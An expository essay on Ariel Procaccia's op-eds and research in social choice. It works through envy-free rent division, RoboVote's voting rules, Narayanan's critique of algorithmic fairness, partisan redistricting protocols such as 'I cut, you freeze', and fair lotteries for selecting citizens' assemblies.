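# Ariel Procaccia's public writing on algorithms, fairness, democracy and AI

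## Procaccia's public writing and his case for provable fairness

Ariel Procaccia is a computer scientist at Harvard University who studies how groups of people can divide things and make decisions fairly. He taught at Carnegie Mellon University from 2011 until he moved to Harvard in January 2020. He is also a visiting researcher at Meta Superintelligence Labs. His field is social choice, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one collective decision. Researchers in this field work with axioms, which are precise properties that a fair or sensible procedure should always satisfy. They look for procedures with provable guarantees, which are properties that are mathematically certain to hold under the stated assumptions.

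Since 2016 Procaccia has also argued for this work in the general press. His publications page lists 20 opinion and expository pieces, the first in *Wired* in December 2016 and the latest in the *New York Times* in February 2026. Thirteen appeared in Bloomberg Opinion, four in the *Washington Post*, and one each in *Wired*, *Scientific American* and the *New York Times*. Most date from 2019 and 2020, when he was a regular Bloomberg contributor. The pieces on electoral districts, on choosing representatives by lottery and on AI draw most directly on his research. Seven Bloomberg columns are less closely tied to it, with headlines on statistical significance, quantum computing, homeopathy in the film *Frozen 2*, peer review, academic conferences and, twice, Covid-19.

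In the *Washington Post* in November 2020, Procaccia argued that social media may have contributed to that year's record election turnout. In his *New York Times* piece, he uses global rankings that put Chinese universities ahead in research as an example of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

### Define fairness, then build the algorithm

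Procaccia repeatedly makes a two-step argument in his work. He put it most concisely in *Can AI strengthen democracy and improve collective decision-making?*, a 2025 interview with Harvard's engineering school (SEAS). Whether the task is to select a citizens' assembly or to help roommates split the rent, he said, the challenge is to "define fairness precisely, then build algorithms that bring that definition to life."

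In the same interview, he explained why he would apply this method to democracy. He argued that trust in institutions is low, polarization is high, and the ways people make collective decisions have hardly changed in centuries. Mathematics and computer science now offer tools that nobody had when those institutions took shape, so he thinks it makes sense to try them. The point about new tools is easy to accept. His argument is weaker where it links distrust to procedures. People may distrust a government for what it does, however well it counts their votes, and Procaccia offered no evidence in the interview that better procedures would restore their trust.

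Procaccia (2019), in *AI Researchers Are Pushing Bias Out of Algorithms*, applied the same two steps to machine learning. He wrote this Bloomberg column after several reports that software for bail recommendations, facial recognition and online advertising disadvantaged women and people of color. He explained that researchers first have to define fairness mathematically, and he saw "an embarrassment of riches" in the dozens of proposals under consideration. Then they have to apply a definition, by modifying the learning algorithm or adjusting its output.

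Much of the column gives evidence that this effort was well under way. Two new conferences on ethical AI had drawn more than 400 paper submissions between them in 2019. At the 2018 International Conference on Machine Learning, five of 2,473 papers won awards, and two of those dealt with fairness. Computer scientists were teaching ethics courses at Carnegie Mellon, Cornell and Stanford, and Carnegie Mellon's new bachelor's degree in AI, which Procaccia helped to design, required one. This evidence shows effort, but it doesn't show whether a bail tool treats defendants better than it did before.

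Having many definitions of fairness is also a difficulty, because they can conflict. The standard example is COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica reported in 2016 that its false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders it flagged as high risk, was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Yet COMPAS met another fairness criterion, calibration, under which a given score corresponds to the same likelihood of reoffending in every group. The two criteria may be impossible to satisfy together. Mathematicians can prove that such a conflict exists, but the proof does not establish which criterion a court should give up.

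Procaccia conceded in the column that, barring massive regulation, all this research would be futile if the large technology companies had an interest in keeping things as they were. He thought they did not, because they want to avoid bad publicity and satisfy conscientious employees. He also gave what he called a more subtle reason: the experts who shape AI at these companies belong to the same community as the academics and share its principles. He named some "danger zones", including autonomous weapons, the future of work and, further off, a superintelligent system that does not act in humanity's interests, but he believed the AI community could handle them.

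The record since then supports his first two reasons better than his third. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2025) lists several cases in which an organization addressed a discriminatory algorithm. Facebook, for instance, changed how it targeted advertisements, and Amazon scrapped a résumé screener with a gender bias. Narayanan credits public scrutiny and actual or threatened legal action for every one of these responses.

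### Envy-freeness and the rent

The method is most convincing in fair division, the part of social choice that deals with sharing goods and costs. Procaccia (2020), in a short essay for *Communications of the ACM*, traces the subject to the Polish mathematician Hugo Steinhaus, who worked on it in the early 1940s while hiding from the Nazis. Steinhaus asked how to divide a cake among people who like different parts of it. In Procaccia's account, his main insight was that fairness can be defined mathematically. The dominant definition came to be envy-freeness, which means that nobody would rather have another person's share.

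The old solution for two people sharing a cake is for one to cut and the other to choose. Larger groups are much harder. In 1995, Steven Brams and Alan Taylor found a procedure for any number of people, but for some preferences it can take arbitrarily many steps. In 2016, Haris Aziz and Simon Mackenzie found a procedure with a limit on the number of steps. Even for two people, though, that limit is so large that the count of its digits itself has almost 20,000 digits. A definition of fairness can therefore be clear and provably satisfiable but still useless in practice.

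Rent is easier to divide fairly, because money can make up for the difference between a good room and a bad one. In November 2014 Procaccia and Jonathan Goldman, then an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon, launched Spliddit, a free website with tools for everyday division problems. Nisarg Shah, a former student of Procaccia's, joined soon after the launch. Shah (2017) reports in *Making the World Fairer* that people had used the site's rent tool more than 25,000 times within about two and a half years. The site closed in 2022, and Shah and Soroush Ebadian later brought it back.

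Each roommate divides the total rent among the rooms according to how much each room is worth to them. The algorithm then assigns the rooms and sets a price for each. A roommate's gain is the value they placed on their assigned room minus its price, and the outcome is envy-free if nobody would gain more from another room at its price.

Suppose the rent is $1,000 for two rooms. Ana values the large room at $700 and the small one at $300, while Ben values them at $600 and $400. Ana takes the large room at some price *p*, and Ben takes the small one at 1,000 − *p*. Ana's gain is 700 − *p*. If she swapped with Ben, she would gain 300 − (1,000 − *p*), or *p* − 700, so she does not envy him as long as *p* is at most $700. By the same calculation, Ben does not envy Ana as long as *p* is at least $600.

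| Price of the large room | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Envy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $200 | −$100 | Ben envies Ana |
| $600 | $100 | $0 | none |
| $650 | $50 | $50 | none |
| $700 | $0 | $100 | none |
| $750 | −$50 | $150 | Ana envies Ben |

So an equal split fails, and any price from $600 to $700 works. If Ben got the large room instead, no price would work, because he would want to pay at most $600 for it and Ana would envy him unless he paid at least $700.

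That still leaves a hundred-dollar range in which to set the price. At $600 neither roommate envies the other, but Ana gets the whole benefit of the arrangement and Ben gets none. In 2016 Procaccia published a paper on this problem with Kobi Gal, Moshe Mash and Yair Zick. They argue in the abstract, which Procaccia reproduces on his website, that envy-freeness alone cannot guarantee results that people find intuitive and acceptable. They propose choosing the envy-free division that makes the smallest gain as large as possible, which they call the maximin solution. In the example, this sets the price at $650, and each roommate gains $50.

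Spliddit has used the maximin rule since April 2015. The researchers also asked Spliddit users to judge divisions of their own rent, and the users rated the maximin solution significantly fairer than arbitrary envy-free ones. Shah explains that real cases matter because people dividing invented apartments in a laboratory care only about the payment they receive, and hardly about envy. The finding is good evidence for maximin over other envy-free divisions. But because the study compared only envy-free solutions, it does not show that people prefer an envy-free division to an equal split or to haggling.

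Spliddit's website promises "indisputable fairness guarantees", a phrase that *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing* (2020) highlights. The theorem behind the rent tool is beyond dispute, but it depends on a condition. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2024) write in *Multi-Apartment Rent Division* that an envy-free solution always exists if preferences are quasi-linear, which means that a person's satisfaction is value minus price. A tight budget violates that condition. If Ana cannot pay more than $550 a month, she cannot afford her share under any division in the table's envy-free range, however much she values the large room. Spliddit's users noticed this and asked for a version with budget limits.

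The guarantee also covers only the values that people report. If Ana knew Ben's numbers, she could claim to value the rooms at $601 and $399. The envy-free range would shrink to a single dollar, and the maximin price would fall to $600.50, saving her $49.50. Shah answers that roommates who don't know each other's preferences have good reason to be truthful, since a false report could leave them envying someone. That is plausible for strangers, but less so for old friends who have toured the apartment together and may know each other's preferences.

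### Picking a winner from rankings

Voting is harder, because everyone must accept the same result and nobody is paid compensation. Procaccia's first op-ed, *Science Can Restore America's Faith in Democracy*, appeared in *Wired* on December 16, 2016. Procaccia (2016) describes its subject as computational social choice "and a bit of politics" in *Op-ed in Wired*, a notice on his website. The previous month, he and his colleagues had launched RoboVote, a free site that does for group decisions what Spliddit does for division.

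Procaccia explained why he built the site in Carnegie Mellon's launch announcement, *RoboVote Helps Groups Make Decisions Using AI-Driven Methods* (Spice, 2016). The rules used in political elections "are not good, but they are difficult to change", he said, whereas on a website researchers can implement the rules they think best. The question of which rules are best is less settled than his remark suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, results in social choice theory suggest that no single method is best in all situations, and there is little agreement about which one the United States should adopt.

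RoboVote handles two kinds of question. One is what the site's makers call an objective poll, where voters try to guess a right answer, such as which company will earn the most next quarter. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, pioneered this approach by treating votes as noisy evidence of the truth. Later researchers assumed that voters' errors were random in some specified way. RoboVote's algorithms do not depend on any assumption about the structure of the errors, and are designed to find the outcome that is provably as close as possible to the truth.

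A subjective poll, such as where to have lunch, has no right answer, and the aim is to make people as happy as possible overall. Caragiannis, Nath and colleagues, including Procaccia and Shah, set out the theory in *Subset Selection Via Implicit Utilitarian Voting* (2016). They contrast it with the traditional approach of writing down axioms and looking for a rule that satisfies them. They look instead for the rule that does best on total utility, the sum of how much each voter values the winner. But RoboVote collects only rankings, and a ranking does not show whether someone slightly prefers Thai food to pizza or cannot stand pizza.

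The solution is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss, assuming that every voter has hidden utilities that add up to 1 and agree with the ranking they submitted. An option's regret is the most total utility the group could be losing by choosing it over some rival, averaged over the voters. For a single winner, this is easy to calculate by hand. A voter who prefers the rival and ranks it first could lose at most 1, since they might care about nothing else. If they rank the rival second, the loss is at most 1/2, because their first choice must be worth at least as much. If they rank it third, the loss is at most 1/3, and so on. Voters who prefer the option to the rival add nothing.

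Ten friends are choosing lunch. Four rank Thai first, then pizza, then sushi. Three rank pizza first, then sushi, then Thai. The last three rank sushi first, then pizza, then Thai. Thai wins a simple count of first choices, with four votes. But six people prefer pizza to Thai, three ranking pizza first and three ranking it second, so the worst-case loss from choosing Thai is 3 + 3/2, or 4.5. The worst-case loss is 4 for pizza, because four people rank Thai first, and 5 for sushi. The rule picks pizza because its worst-case loss is the smallest.

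Before the launch, Caragiannis and colleagues assigned polls with a single winner to a related rule, which uses the ratio between the best possible total and the one achieved instead of the difference. They put the regret rule on the site for choosing several options. In their simulations, with eight voters and ten options, the regret rule beat the ratio rule even when judged by the ratio. It also beat nine well-known voting rules in every case except choosing a single winner from a set of real ratings of jokes.

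Making everyone's utilities add up to 1 is a value judgment, because it gives the friend with a shellfish allergy exactly as much weight as the friend who would eat anything. That is tolerable when choosing lunch, since someone will mention the allergy.

### Narayanan's objection

Narayanan objects to the first step, the search for an exact definition. He co-wrote *Fairness and Machine Learning*, a textbook of the field, and describes writing it as an exercise in disillusionment. He argues that the question of whether an algorithm can be fair has two meanings. It may concern the algorithm's statistical properties, which he says have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes for people". Or it may concern the whole system of decision-making, including the officials who use the algorithm and the people it affects, which no one can assess by studying the algorithm alone. He calls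 it a category error to treat an answer to the first question as an answer to the second.

Narayanan asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS. Courts would still be using it to help decide whom to jail for crimes they had not yet committed, and whether that is just would still be an open question. Hiring software is a clearer case. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let independent auditors test whether the products can predict job performance. One tool gave a candidate's video a much higher score after testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A useless product can pass a bias audit, which resembles the problem Procaccia later saw in university rankings, where the measure has become the target.

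Narayanan's objection depends on a gap between a formal property and the real result, and that gap is very small in Spliddit's case. He limits his essay to algorithmic decision-making systems, and most of his examples involve predictions about people who have no say in the matter. Spliddit makes no predictions and works from what the roommates themselves report. Its guarantee describes the outcome they will live with, so Ben, by his own numbers, would not trade places with Ana.

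In 2020, Procaccia drew a similar distinction between fair division, which starts from people's preferences, and machine learning, where fairness means the absence of bias. But he also wrote that envy-freeness can and should help guide the design of ethical AI, a much bolder claim. Envy-freeness works for rent because people want different rooms, whereas practically every defendant in a bail hearing wants to be released. Anyone detained will envy anyone set free, so an envy-free rule would have to give all defendants the same chance of release, whatever risk they pose.

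Part of the objection still applies to the apartment. Envy-freeness compares the roommates with each other and takes the $1,000 rent as given, even if the landlord is charging far too much. It also measures desire in dollars, so Ana may get the large room because she has more money. *Camels, Dummy, and the Importance of Context*, a critique from within economic design, makes the related point that axioms can be meaningless in the setting where someone applies them. Spliddit ran into a case of this kind. Shah recounts that a user who was trying out the tool for dividing goods, with an inheritance in mind, found a simple example in which the result seemed plainly unfair. In May 2016 the team replaced the algorithm with one that had stronger guarantees. It helped that the person affected could see the result and complain. The original guarantee had missed something that mattered, as Narayanan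 would expect, and a better definition partly fixed the problem, as Procaccia would expect.

The objection is stronger for elections, because citizens cannot opt out of the result the way friends choosing a restaurant can ignore RoboVote. Whether to maximize total utility, protect minorities or keep the count simple enough to check by hand is a question of values. Narayanan holds that such questions belong to democratic politics, where scholars may try to persuade the public but have no authority to decide for it. On this view, the difficulty of changing election rules, which Procaccia mentions almost in passing, is most of the problem. The same is true of his proposals for drawing electoral districts and selecting citizens' assemblies, and of combining people's preferences to guide AI, because each guarantee has to work inside an institution that somebody else controls.

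Procaccia and Narayanan are closer than their quarrel suggests. Narayanan wants public bodies that use algorithms to state their goals openly, and wants those goals to reflect "a considered compromise between stakeholders". Reaching such a compromise is a social choice problem. Following the political scientist Charles Lindblom, he doubts whether people can rank their values in the abstract, before they see the policies those values lead to. RoboVote's users, at least, rank actual options rather than abstract values.

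## Drawing electoral districts as a game between two parties

American states redraw their congressional districts every ten years, after the census, and in most states the legislature draws the map. A party that controls the legislature can gerrymander, or draw the lines for political advantage, by packing many of its opponents' voters into a few districts and scattering the rest across districts where they will lose. *A Partisan Districting Protocol with Provably Nonpartisan Outcomes* (Pegden, Procaccia and Yu, 2017) gives the example of Pennsylvania in 2012, where 51 percent of voters chose Democrats for the House of Representatives but Republicans won 13 of the 18 seats.

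The usual remedy for unfair electoral maps is to have somebody neutral draw them, such as an independent commission. In February 2018, Procaccia and the Carnegie Mellon mathematician Wesley Pegden argued in the *Washington Post* that a state can get a fair map without neutral map-drawers if the two parties check each other. They adapted the cut-and-choose method of sharing a cake. The op-ed presents a protocol they had analyzed with Dingli Yu, according to *Op-ed about redistricting in the Washington Post* (2018), a notice on Procaccia's website.

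### I cut, you freeze

For a state with *n* districts, the protocol runs as follows.

1. The first party draws a complete map of *n* districts and hands it to the second party.
2. The second party freezes one of these districts, which nobody can change afterwards. It redraws the rest of the state into *n* − 1 districts and hands the map back.
3. The first party freezes one of the new districts, redraws what is left into *n* − 2, and so on until the parties have frozen every district.

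Each party draws about half of the final districts, but its opponent chooses which of its proposed districts to freeze. In a simpler version, each party freezes a district it has drawn itself, which in theory gives both parties almost exactly their proportional share of seats. Pegden and colleagues rejected this version because each party could then draw half the districts however it liked, for example to protect its incumbents or pack a minority group into one seat.

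The analysis of seats ignores geography, so a district can combine any voters in the state. It assumes that every voter is loyal to one of two parties and that both parties know who votes for whom. A bare majority is enough to win a district. Both parties are assumed to play perfectly and to care only about the number of seats they win.

Suppose a state has 100 districts and the smaller party has 40 percent of the vote. When the larger party draws, it gives every district the same 60–40 mix, so it wins whichever one the smaller party freezes. When the smaller party draws, it creates some districts it would win and others with none of its supporters. The larger party's best reply is to freeze a district where it has all the voters. It wins that seat, but uses a whole district of its supporters when just over half as many would have been enough.

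The smaller party therefore loses every early district while its share of the remaining voters rises. If its statewide share is *α*, its share when *k* districts remain is roughly *α*√(*n*/*k*). This reaches one half when *k* is 4*α*²*n*, and from then on the parties split the remaining seats evenly. In the example, the larger party wins the first 36 districts, and each party wins 32 of the last 64. With many districts, then, a party's share of the seats approaches

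- 2*α*² if *α* is at most 1/2, and
- 1 − 2(1 − *α*)² if *α* is more than 1/2.

A party with 40 percent of the vote gets 32 percent of the seats (2 × 0.4²). If it drew the map alone, it could win up to about 80 percent by giving itself a bare majority in as many districts as possible.

| Share of the vote | Seats if it draws alone | Seats under the protocol | Seats if its opponent draws alone |
|---|---|---|---|
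| 20% | 40% | 8% | 0% |
| 40% | 80% | 32% | 0% |
| 60% | 100% | 68% | 20% |
| 80% | 100% | 92% | 60% |

The protocol is much fairer than letting one party draw the districts, and a party with less than half of the vote can never win most of the seats. But it does not allocate seats in proportion to votes, and it disadvantages small parties. The outcomes are "nonpartisan" in the sense that, with many districts, the same share of the vote earns either party the same share of the seats.

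The second guarantee limits packing. Suppose one party wants to concentrate a group of voters, as numerous as the population of one district, in a single district. The other party can always keep any district from containing more than 2/√*n* of the group, where *n* is the number of districts. It does this by spreading the group evenly whenever it draws and by choosing carefully which district to freeze. The limit is a third of the group with 36 districts, but with four it is the whole group, so the guarantee offers no protection.

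This proof takes some account of geography, since it also covers districts that have to be connected. But the protocol does not prevent the opposite tactic of splitting a group so thinly that it cannot elect anyone. It even lets each party break up a group that would rather stay together.

### The 2019 column and the courts

Procaccia's next op-ed on the subject, Bloomberg Opinion's *To Beat Gerrymandering, Do the Math*, discusses the protocol only briefly. He wrote it in May 2019, when the Supreme Court was about to rule on maps from North Carolina and Maryland, and he defended outlier detection as the remedy. A computer draws thousands of random maps that obey the legal and geographical rules but ignore party. If the real map favors one party more than almost all of the random ones, someone probably designed it that way.

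In North Carolina in 2018, the two parties split the vote almost evenly, but Republicans won ten seats and Democrats won three. A team led by Jonathan Mattingly at Duke University generated 24,000 random maps, and only 162 of them gave such a lopsided result.

Three justices had suggested at the hearing that this test would amount to requiring proportional representation. Procaccia offered a good counterexample from Massachusetts, where George W. Bush won 35 percent of the vote in 2000. Proportionality would give Republicans three or four of the state's nine seats. But Bush's voters were spread so evenly that nobody could have drawn a single district where they were the majority, so a map with nine Democratic seats would pass the outlier test.

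Procaccia answered another critic too quickly. The political scientist Michael McDonald had said there are so many possible maps that nobody can tell how random a sample is. Procaccia replied that statistics exists to draw conclusions about large populations from samples. But those conclusions are sound only if the sample is representative, which was McDonald's point. Procaccia gives a better reply at the end of the column, where he mentions a 2017 proof, co-written by Pegden, that a rigorous test doesn't need perfectly random samples.

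The next month, in *Rucho v. Common Cause*, the Supreme Court ruled that federal courts should not decide partisan gerrymandering cases. But Benadè and Procaccia (2020) write in *Abating Gerrymandering by Mandating Fairness* that the method played a key role when state courts in Pennsylvania and North Carolina struck down congressional maps.

Outlier detection can show a court that a map is unfair, but the state then needs a new one. The column presents "I cut, you freeze" as one of several ways to draw a replacement. Another is the shortest splitline algorithm, which ignores politics and is simple enough for a legislature to write into law.

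### Geography, law and the first move

Pegden and colleagues acknowledge that real parties could not play the game perfectly. Democrats and Republicans are often neighbors, so nobody can draw a district that is 100 percent loyal to one side, and no party would feel safe with 50.1 percent. The researchers expected the exact formula to fail in practice but the general pattern to hold. Their expectation is reasonable for a state with distinct Democratic and Republican areas. But in Massachusetts, no legal map would have won Bush's party a seat, so the protocol could not have done so either.

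The protocol can easily accommodate legal requirements, because each party just has to draw legal maps. The parties can always complete a legal map, since after one freezes a district, the rest of the map it received is already a legal way to finish. But someone has to judge whether a map is legal. Many states require compact districts, and according to Benadè and Procaccia, only six specify how to measure compactness. If the parties disagree about a strangely shaped district, the state still has to find someone neutral to decide, though that person would have less power than a map-drawer.

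Moving first can help a party a lot in small states, though Pegden and colleagues expected it to make little difference. In a state with two districts, the first party draws the whole map, because freezing one district also settles the other. Mixon and Villar (2018), in *Utility Ghost*, worked this out for New Hampshire, using the state's nearly tied 2016 presidential vote. They found seven possible maps that keep counties whole and give the districts roughly equal populations. Six give each party one seat, and the seventh gives both to the Democrats, who would choose it if they moved first. Even with ten districts, a party with 40 percent of the vote wins four seats if it moves first and three if it doesn't, according to Pegden and colleagues' exact formula.

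Mixon and Villar propose a different game, in which the parties take turns assigning one precinct at a time to a district. In New Hampshire, each party wins one seat if both play perfectly, whoever starts. Liang and Amenta proved in *The Fairness of Redistricting Ghost* (2024) that, in a model of this game without geography, the smaller party can always get within one seat of its proportional share, rounded to a whole number. They write that "I cut, you freeze" has the same property, but the formula gives a smaller party with 40 percent of the vote only 32 of 100 seats, and the property would require at least 39.

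In the bisection protocol, one party divides the state into two halves, the other divides each half in two, and they keep alternating until each piece is a single district. Ludden, Swamy and colleagues tested this protocol and "I cut, you freeze" on a map of Iowa that kept counties whole (*A Bisection Protocol for Political Redistricting*, 2022). Both produced better plans than the one Iowa was using, on three popular measures of fairness. This is evidence that such games can work with real geography, but the researchers had to approximate what each party would do because perfect play is too hard to compute at that scale. Liang and Amenta point out that bisection favors the party that goes first when there are few districts.

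The alternative with the fewest moves may be the most practical. In *A Partisan Solution to Partisan Gerrymandering*, Palmer, Schneer and DeLuca (2023) propose that one party draw twice as many districts as the state needs and the other merge them in neighboring pairs. In their simplified Iowa, with five districts and evenly divided voters, either party could win four seats by drawing the map alone. Under their procedure, the party that goes first wins three, still one more than its opponent. Because the procedure has only two moves, it is simple enough to simulate, and they did so for every state that draws congressional districts, finding large reductions in partisan bias.

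### A fairness target instead of a game

By 2020 Procaccia was criticizing his own protocol, "I cut, you freeze." He and Gerdus Benadè wrote that no fixed procedure can accommodate everything that matters in redistricting, and they cited the objection that the protocol produces uncompetitive districts. In the 100-district example, for instance, about half of the first 36 districts contain only the larger party's supporters.

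Benadè, Procaccia and Tucker-Foltz question the need for a game to produce a map if everyone can see how fair the map is. In *You Can Have Your Cake and Redistrict It Too*, published in *Operations Research*, they propose defining a fair result directly and then choosing the best map that meets the definition, for example the most compact one.

Their definition requires each party to win at least its geometric target, a measure from Landau and Su's *Fair Division and Redistricting* (2014). A party's target is the average of the most and the fewest seats it could win under any legal map, rounded down. In Pennsylvania, which had 18 seats, FiveThirtyEight's most favorable map for Democrats gave them nine seats based on the 2016 presidential vote, and its least favorable gave them five. The Democrats' target is seven and the Republicans' is 11. The map that the state's Supreme Court struck down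 gave Democrats five seats.

The target depends on geography. It is zero for Massachusetts Republicans, who could not have won a seat under any legal map in 2016. Without geographical limits, it is roughly proportional to a party's share of the vote. A party with 40 percent of the vote could then win anywhere from none to 80 of 100 seats, so its target is 40, eight more than "I cut, you freeze" would give it.

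Benadè and colleagues proved that a map meeting both targets always exists in a model where each area has its own mix of supporters. If the parties agree on where the voters are, one can turn a party's best map into its worst through steps that each redraw only two districts. Each step changes the party's seat count by at most one, so a count that goes from nine to five has to pass through seven. They also proved the harder result that a suitable map exists when the parties use different data, with each party meeting its target according to its own figures.

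This model still allows a district to consist of scattered pieces, so the researchers also tested the idea with connected districts in six states. They generated 50,000 maps for each state and found some that met both targets every time. When the parties agreed on the data, requiring the targets reduced the best achievable compactness by no more than 3 percent, and only Texas lost a competitive district, going from 13 to 12. The efficiency gap, which compares how many votes each party wastes, was affected more, rising by four to six percentage points in four states.

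The test was not very demanding, because the targets came from the same samples of maps. If the best map in a sample gives a party nine seats and the worst gives it five, the sample will probably include one with seven. The best and worst possible maps could be further apart than those in the sample. Benadè and colleagues suggest that each party could submit the best map it can find for itself, and that the state could calculate the targets from those maps. The parties would then compete again, but only to set the targets.

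The definition also gives a lot of weight to unusual maps. If nearly every legal map gives a party five seats and a single outlier gives it nine, its target is seven. Benadè and Procaccia mention using the average or median over all legal maps instead, which would avoid this. The target works only for two parties. With three, it is unclear what a party's worst and best maps should be, because its result depends on which rival draws the lines. The researchers consider this a minor problem in the United States.

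### Why a party in power would play

In the idealized state, a party with 60 percent of the vote and control of the legislature could win all 100 seats, but under "I cut, you freeze" it would win 68. No theorem gives the party a reason to accept fewer seats, and in most states it doesn't have to. Palmer and colleagues count 31 states where the legislature alone draws the congressional map, including four with only one district. In slightly more than half of the states, voters can't force a change through a ballot initiative.

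They also report that no state had adopted "I cut, you freeze" as of 2023. They attribute this to the difficulty of predicting its results, since politicians are unlikely to accept a procedure without knowing how it would affect their seats. In 2024, Liang and Amenta still described such protocols as a future possibility, but added that independent commissions were also new when Montana introduced the first one in 1974.

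The protocol has better prospects where neither party can impose a map. Virginia's commission, which had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, failed to agree on a map after the 2020 census. "I cut, you freeze" would have given it a way to produce one. A state court that has struck down a map could also order the parties to use the protocol, much as Procaccia suggested in 2019.

The redistricting fights of 2025 and 2026 make voluntary adoption harder to imagine. In August 2025, Texas Republicans redrew their state's map mid-decade to gain up to five seats. In November, California's voters responded by replacing their independent commission's map with one designed to give Democrats about as many, and other states redrew their maps too. The two parties were checking each other by gerrymandering different states. If one state adopted a fair protocol on its own, its ruling party would give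 up seats in Congress while the other party kept the seats it had gained elsewhere. The state would also need a rule against mid-decade redrawing, because the protocol does not stop a later legislature from replacing the map.

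## Choosing assemblies and allotting seats by lottery

Procaccia's writing on sortition, the choice of representatives by lottery instead of election, focuses on citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected residents study a public question and make recommendations. Sortition would give some decisions to people who are not politicians, whereas his redistricting protocols leave politicians in charge of the maps and make them check each other.

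Procaccia makes his fullest case for citizens' assemblies in his 2022 *Scientific American* article, *Citizens’ Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy*. He writes that politicians "grow a spine" as soon as they decide not to run again, and that an assembly is like a legislature whose members have all made that decision. Assembly members owe nothing to parties or outside interests. An assembly also mirrors the population. It typically has about as many women as men, whereas women held 27 percent of the seats in national parliaments in 2024, according to the article's updated online version. Procaccia doesn't discuss the drawback of this independence, which is that voters cannot remove members who serve them badly.

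His main example is Ireland, whose constitution had banned abortion since 1983. Politicians avoided the subject, so parliament convened an assembly with 99 randomly chosen members, who met over several months in 2016 and 2017. A large majority of them recommended legalizing abortion, subject to limits on the length of pregnancy. In a 2018 referendum, 66 percent of voters chose to repeal the ban. Procaccia writes that this outcome would have been almost inconceivable a few years earlier. But he notes that public opinion had already shifted, so the assembly may have changed what politicians dared to propose more than what voters thought.

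Procaccia had considered a more radical version in his September 2019 Bloomberg column *Lotteries Instead of Elections?*, which describes a design by the political scientist Terrill Bouricius. Volunteers chosen by lot would set the agenda and draft bills. A new jury of 400 people, drawn from the whole adult population and required to serve, would then vote on each bill. Procaccia thought this could cure corruption and dependence on donors, but he left open whether anyone should go that far. Much would depend on the "objective information" that jurors receive during their few days of service, and he doesn't explain who would provide it.

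In September 2023, Procaccia and the legal scholar Liav Orgad proposed in the *Washington Post* that a citizens' assembly should write a constitution for Israel. In *Op-ed about the Israeli constitutional crisis in the Washington Post* (2023), a notice on his website, Procaccia said the question was who could be trusted with the job. A Euronews commentary from the previous month, *Israel urgently needs checks and balances before it loses its democratic soul* (2023), made a similar proposal and warned that writing a constitution could itself divide the country further. Ireland is a limited precedent, because its assembly proposed changing one clause of an existing constitution and voters made the final decision. An Israeli assembly would have to draft the whole document, and some other body would still have to give it legal force.

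### Filling 110 seats

Procaccia's own research is about how to select an assembly. He uses Climate Assembly UK to explain the problem. The House of Commons commissioned it in 2019 to discuss how the country could reach its 2050 emissions target. The organizers wrote to 30,000 households, and 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats. The assembly had to match the population on seven criteria: gender, age, region, education, ethnicity, urban or rural residence, and views on climate change. The organizers set a quota of seats for each group. City dwellers, for instance, got 88 seats because they make up about 80 percent of the population.

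About 63 percent of the volunteers had reached the highest level of education, compared with 27 percent of the population. Quotas correct for this, but they make it impossible to give everyone the same chance of being selected. About 1,090 highly educated volunteers competed for roughly 30 seats, so their average chance was about 2.7 percent. The other 640 or so competed for about 80 seats, so their average chance was more than 12 percent.

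The organizers used a greedy algorithm developed by the Sortition Foundation, a British nonprofit. It fills the seats one at a time, each time from the group whose need seems most urgent. As Procaccia (2025) explains in his lecture *Sortition*, the algorithm divides the number of seats each group still needs by the number of its remaining volunteers, then picks someone at random from the group with the highest ratio. If it can no longer meet the quotas, it starts again.

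A small example shows what can go wrong. Two seats must go to a man and a woman, one of them young and the other old. The volunteers are an old man, a young man, an old woman and two young women. At the start, men and old people are equally urgent, with one seat for two volunteers in each group. Suppose the algorithm begins with the men and picks one at random. If it picks the young man, the old woman gets the other seat. If it picks the old man, the two young women have an equal chance of joining him. Each young woman therefore has a 1/4 chance of getting a seat. Starting with the old people gives the same result.

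This calculation assumes that the algorithm skips anyone who would break a quota. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021), a *Nature* paper that Procaccia co-wrote, describes a similar process, in which algorithms choose each new member from people who seem unlikely to cause a quota violation later. If the algorithm instead restarted after drawing someone who broke a quota, each young woman's chance would be 2/7.

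### A lottery over whole assemblies

The fairer algorithm in the *Nature* paper, called LEXIMIN, assigns a probability to each assembly that meets the quotas. A volunteer's chance of being drawn is the sum of the probabilities of all the assemblies that include them. LEXIMIN chooses these probabilities to make the lowest chance of any volunteer as high as possible. If several choices tie, it raises the second-lowest chance as far as it can, and so on.

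In the small case only three pairs are valid: the old man with either of the young women, and the young man with the old woman. If each pair has a 1/3 chance of being drawn, everyone has at least a 1/3 chance of being selected. No lottery can raise this minimum, because every valid pair includes exactly one of the three young volunteers.

| Volunteer | Greedy algorithm | Fairest lottery |
|---|---|---|
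| Old man | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Young man | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Old woman | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Each young woman | 1/4 | 1/3 |

A real assembly has far too many possible panels to list. LEXIMIN therefore starts with a few valid ones and finds the fairest lottery among them. It then adds the panel that would most improve fairness and repeats the process. When no new panel would help, the lottery is provably the fairest possible. For a panel with the same numbers of volunteers and seats as Climate Assembly UK, this took 67 minutes on a laptop.

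When the researchers simulated the greedy algorithm on Climate Assembly UK's volunteers, some had less than a 0.03 percent chance of being selected. The fairer algorithm gave everyone at least a 2.6 percent chance, about 86 times as high. No algorithm could do much better, because the education quota alone limits the lowest chance to about 2.7 percent.

Flanigan and colleagues compared the two algorithms on ten real panels, and LEXIMIN was fairer on all of them. In the median case, 46 percent of the volunteers had a lower chance of being selected under the greedy algorithm than the lowest chance LEXIMIN gave anyone. The people whom the greedy algorithm almost never picked tended to have many characteristics that were overrepresented among the volunteers. The researchers estimated that such people would have to volunteer about 100 times as often as the average citizen to make up for their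 low chances of being picked. That is impossible, because typically 2 to 5 percent of the people invited say yes.

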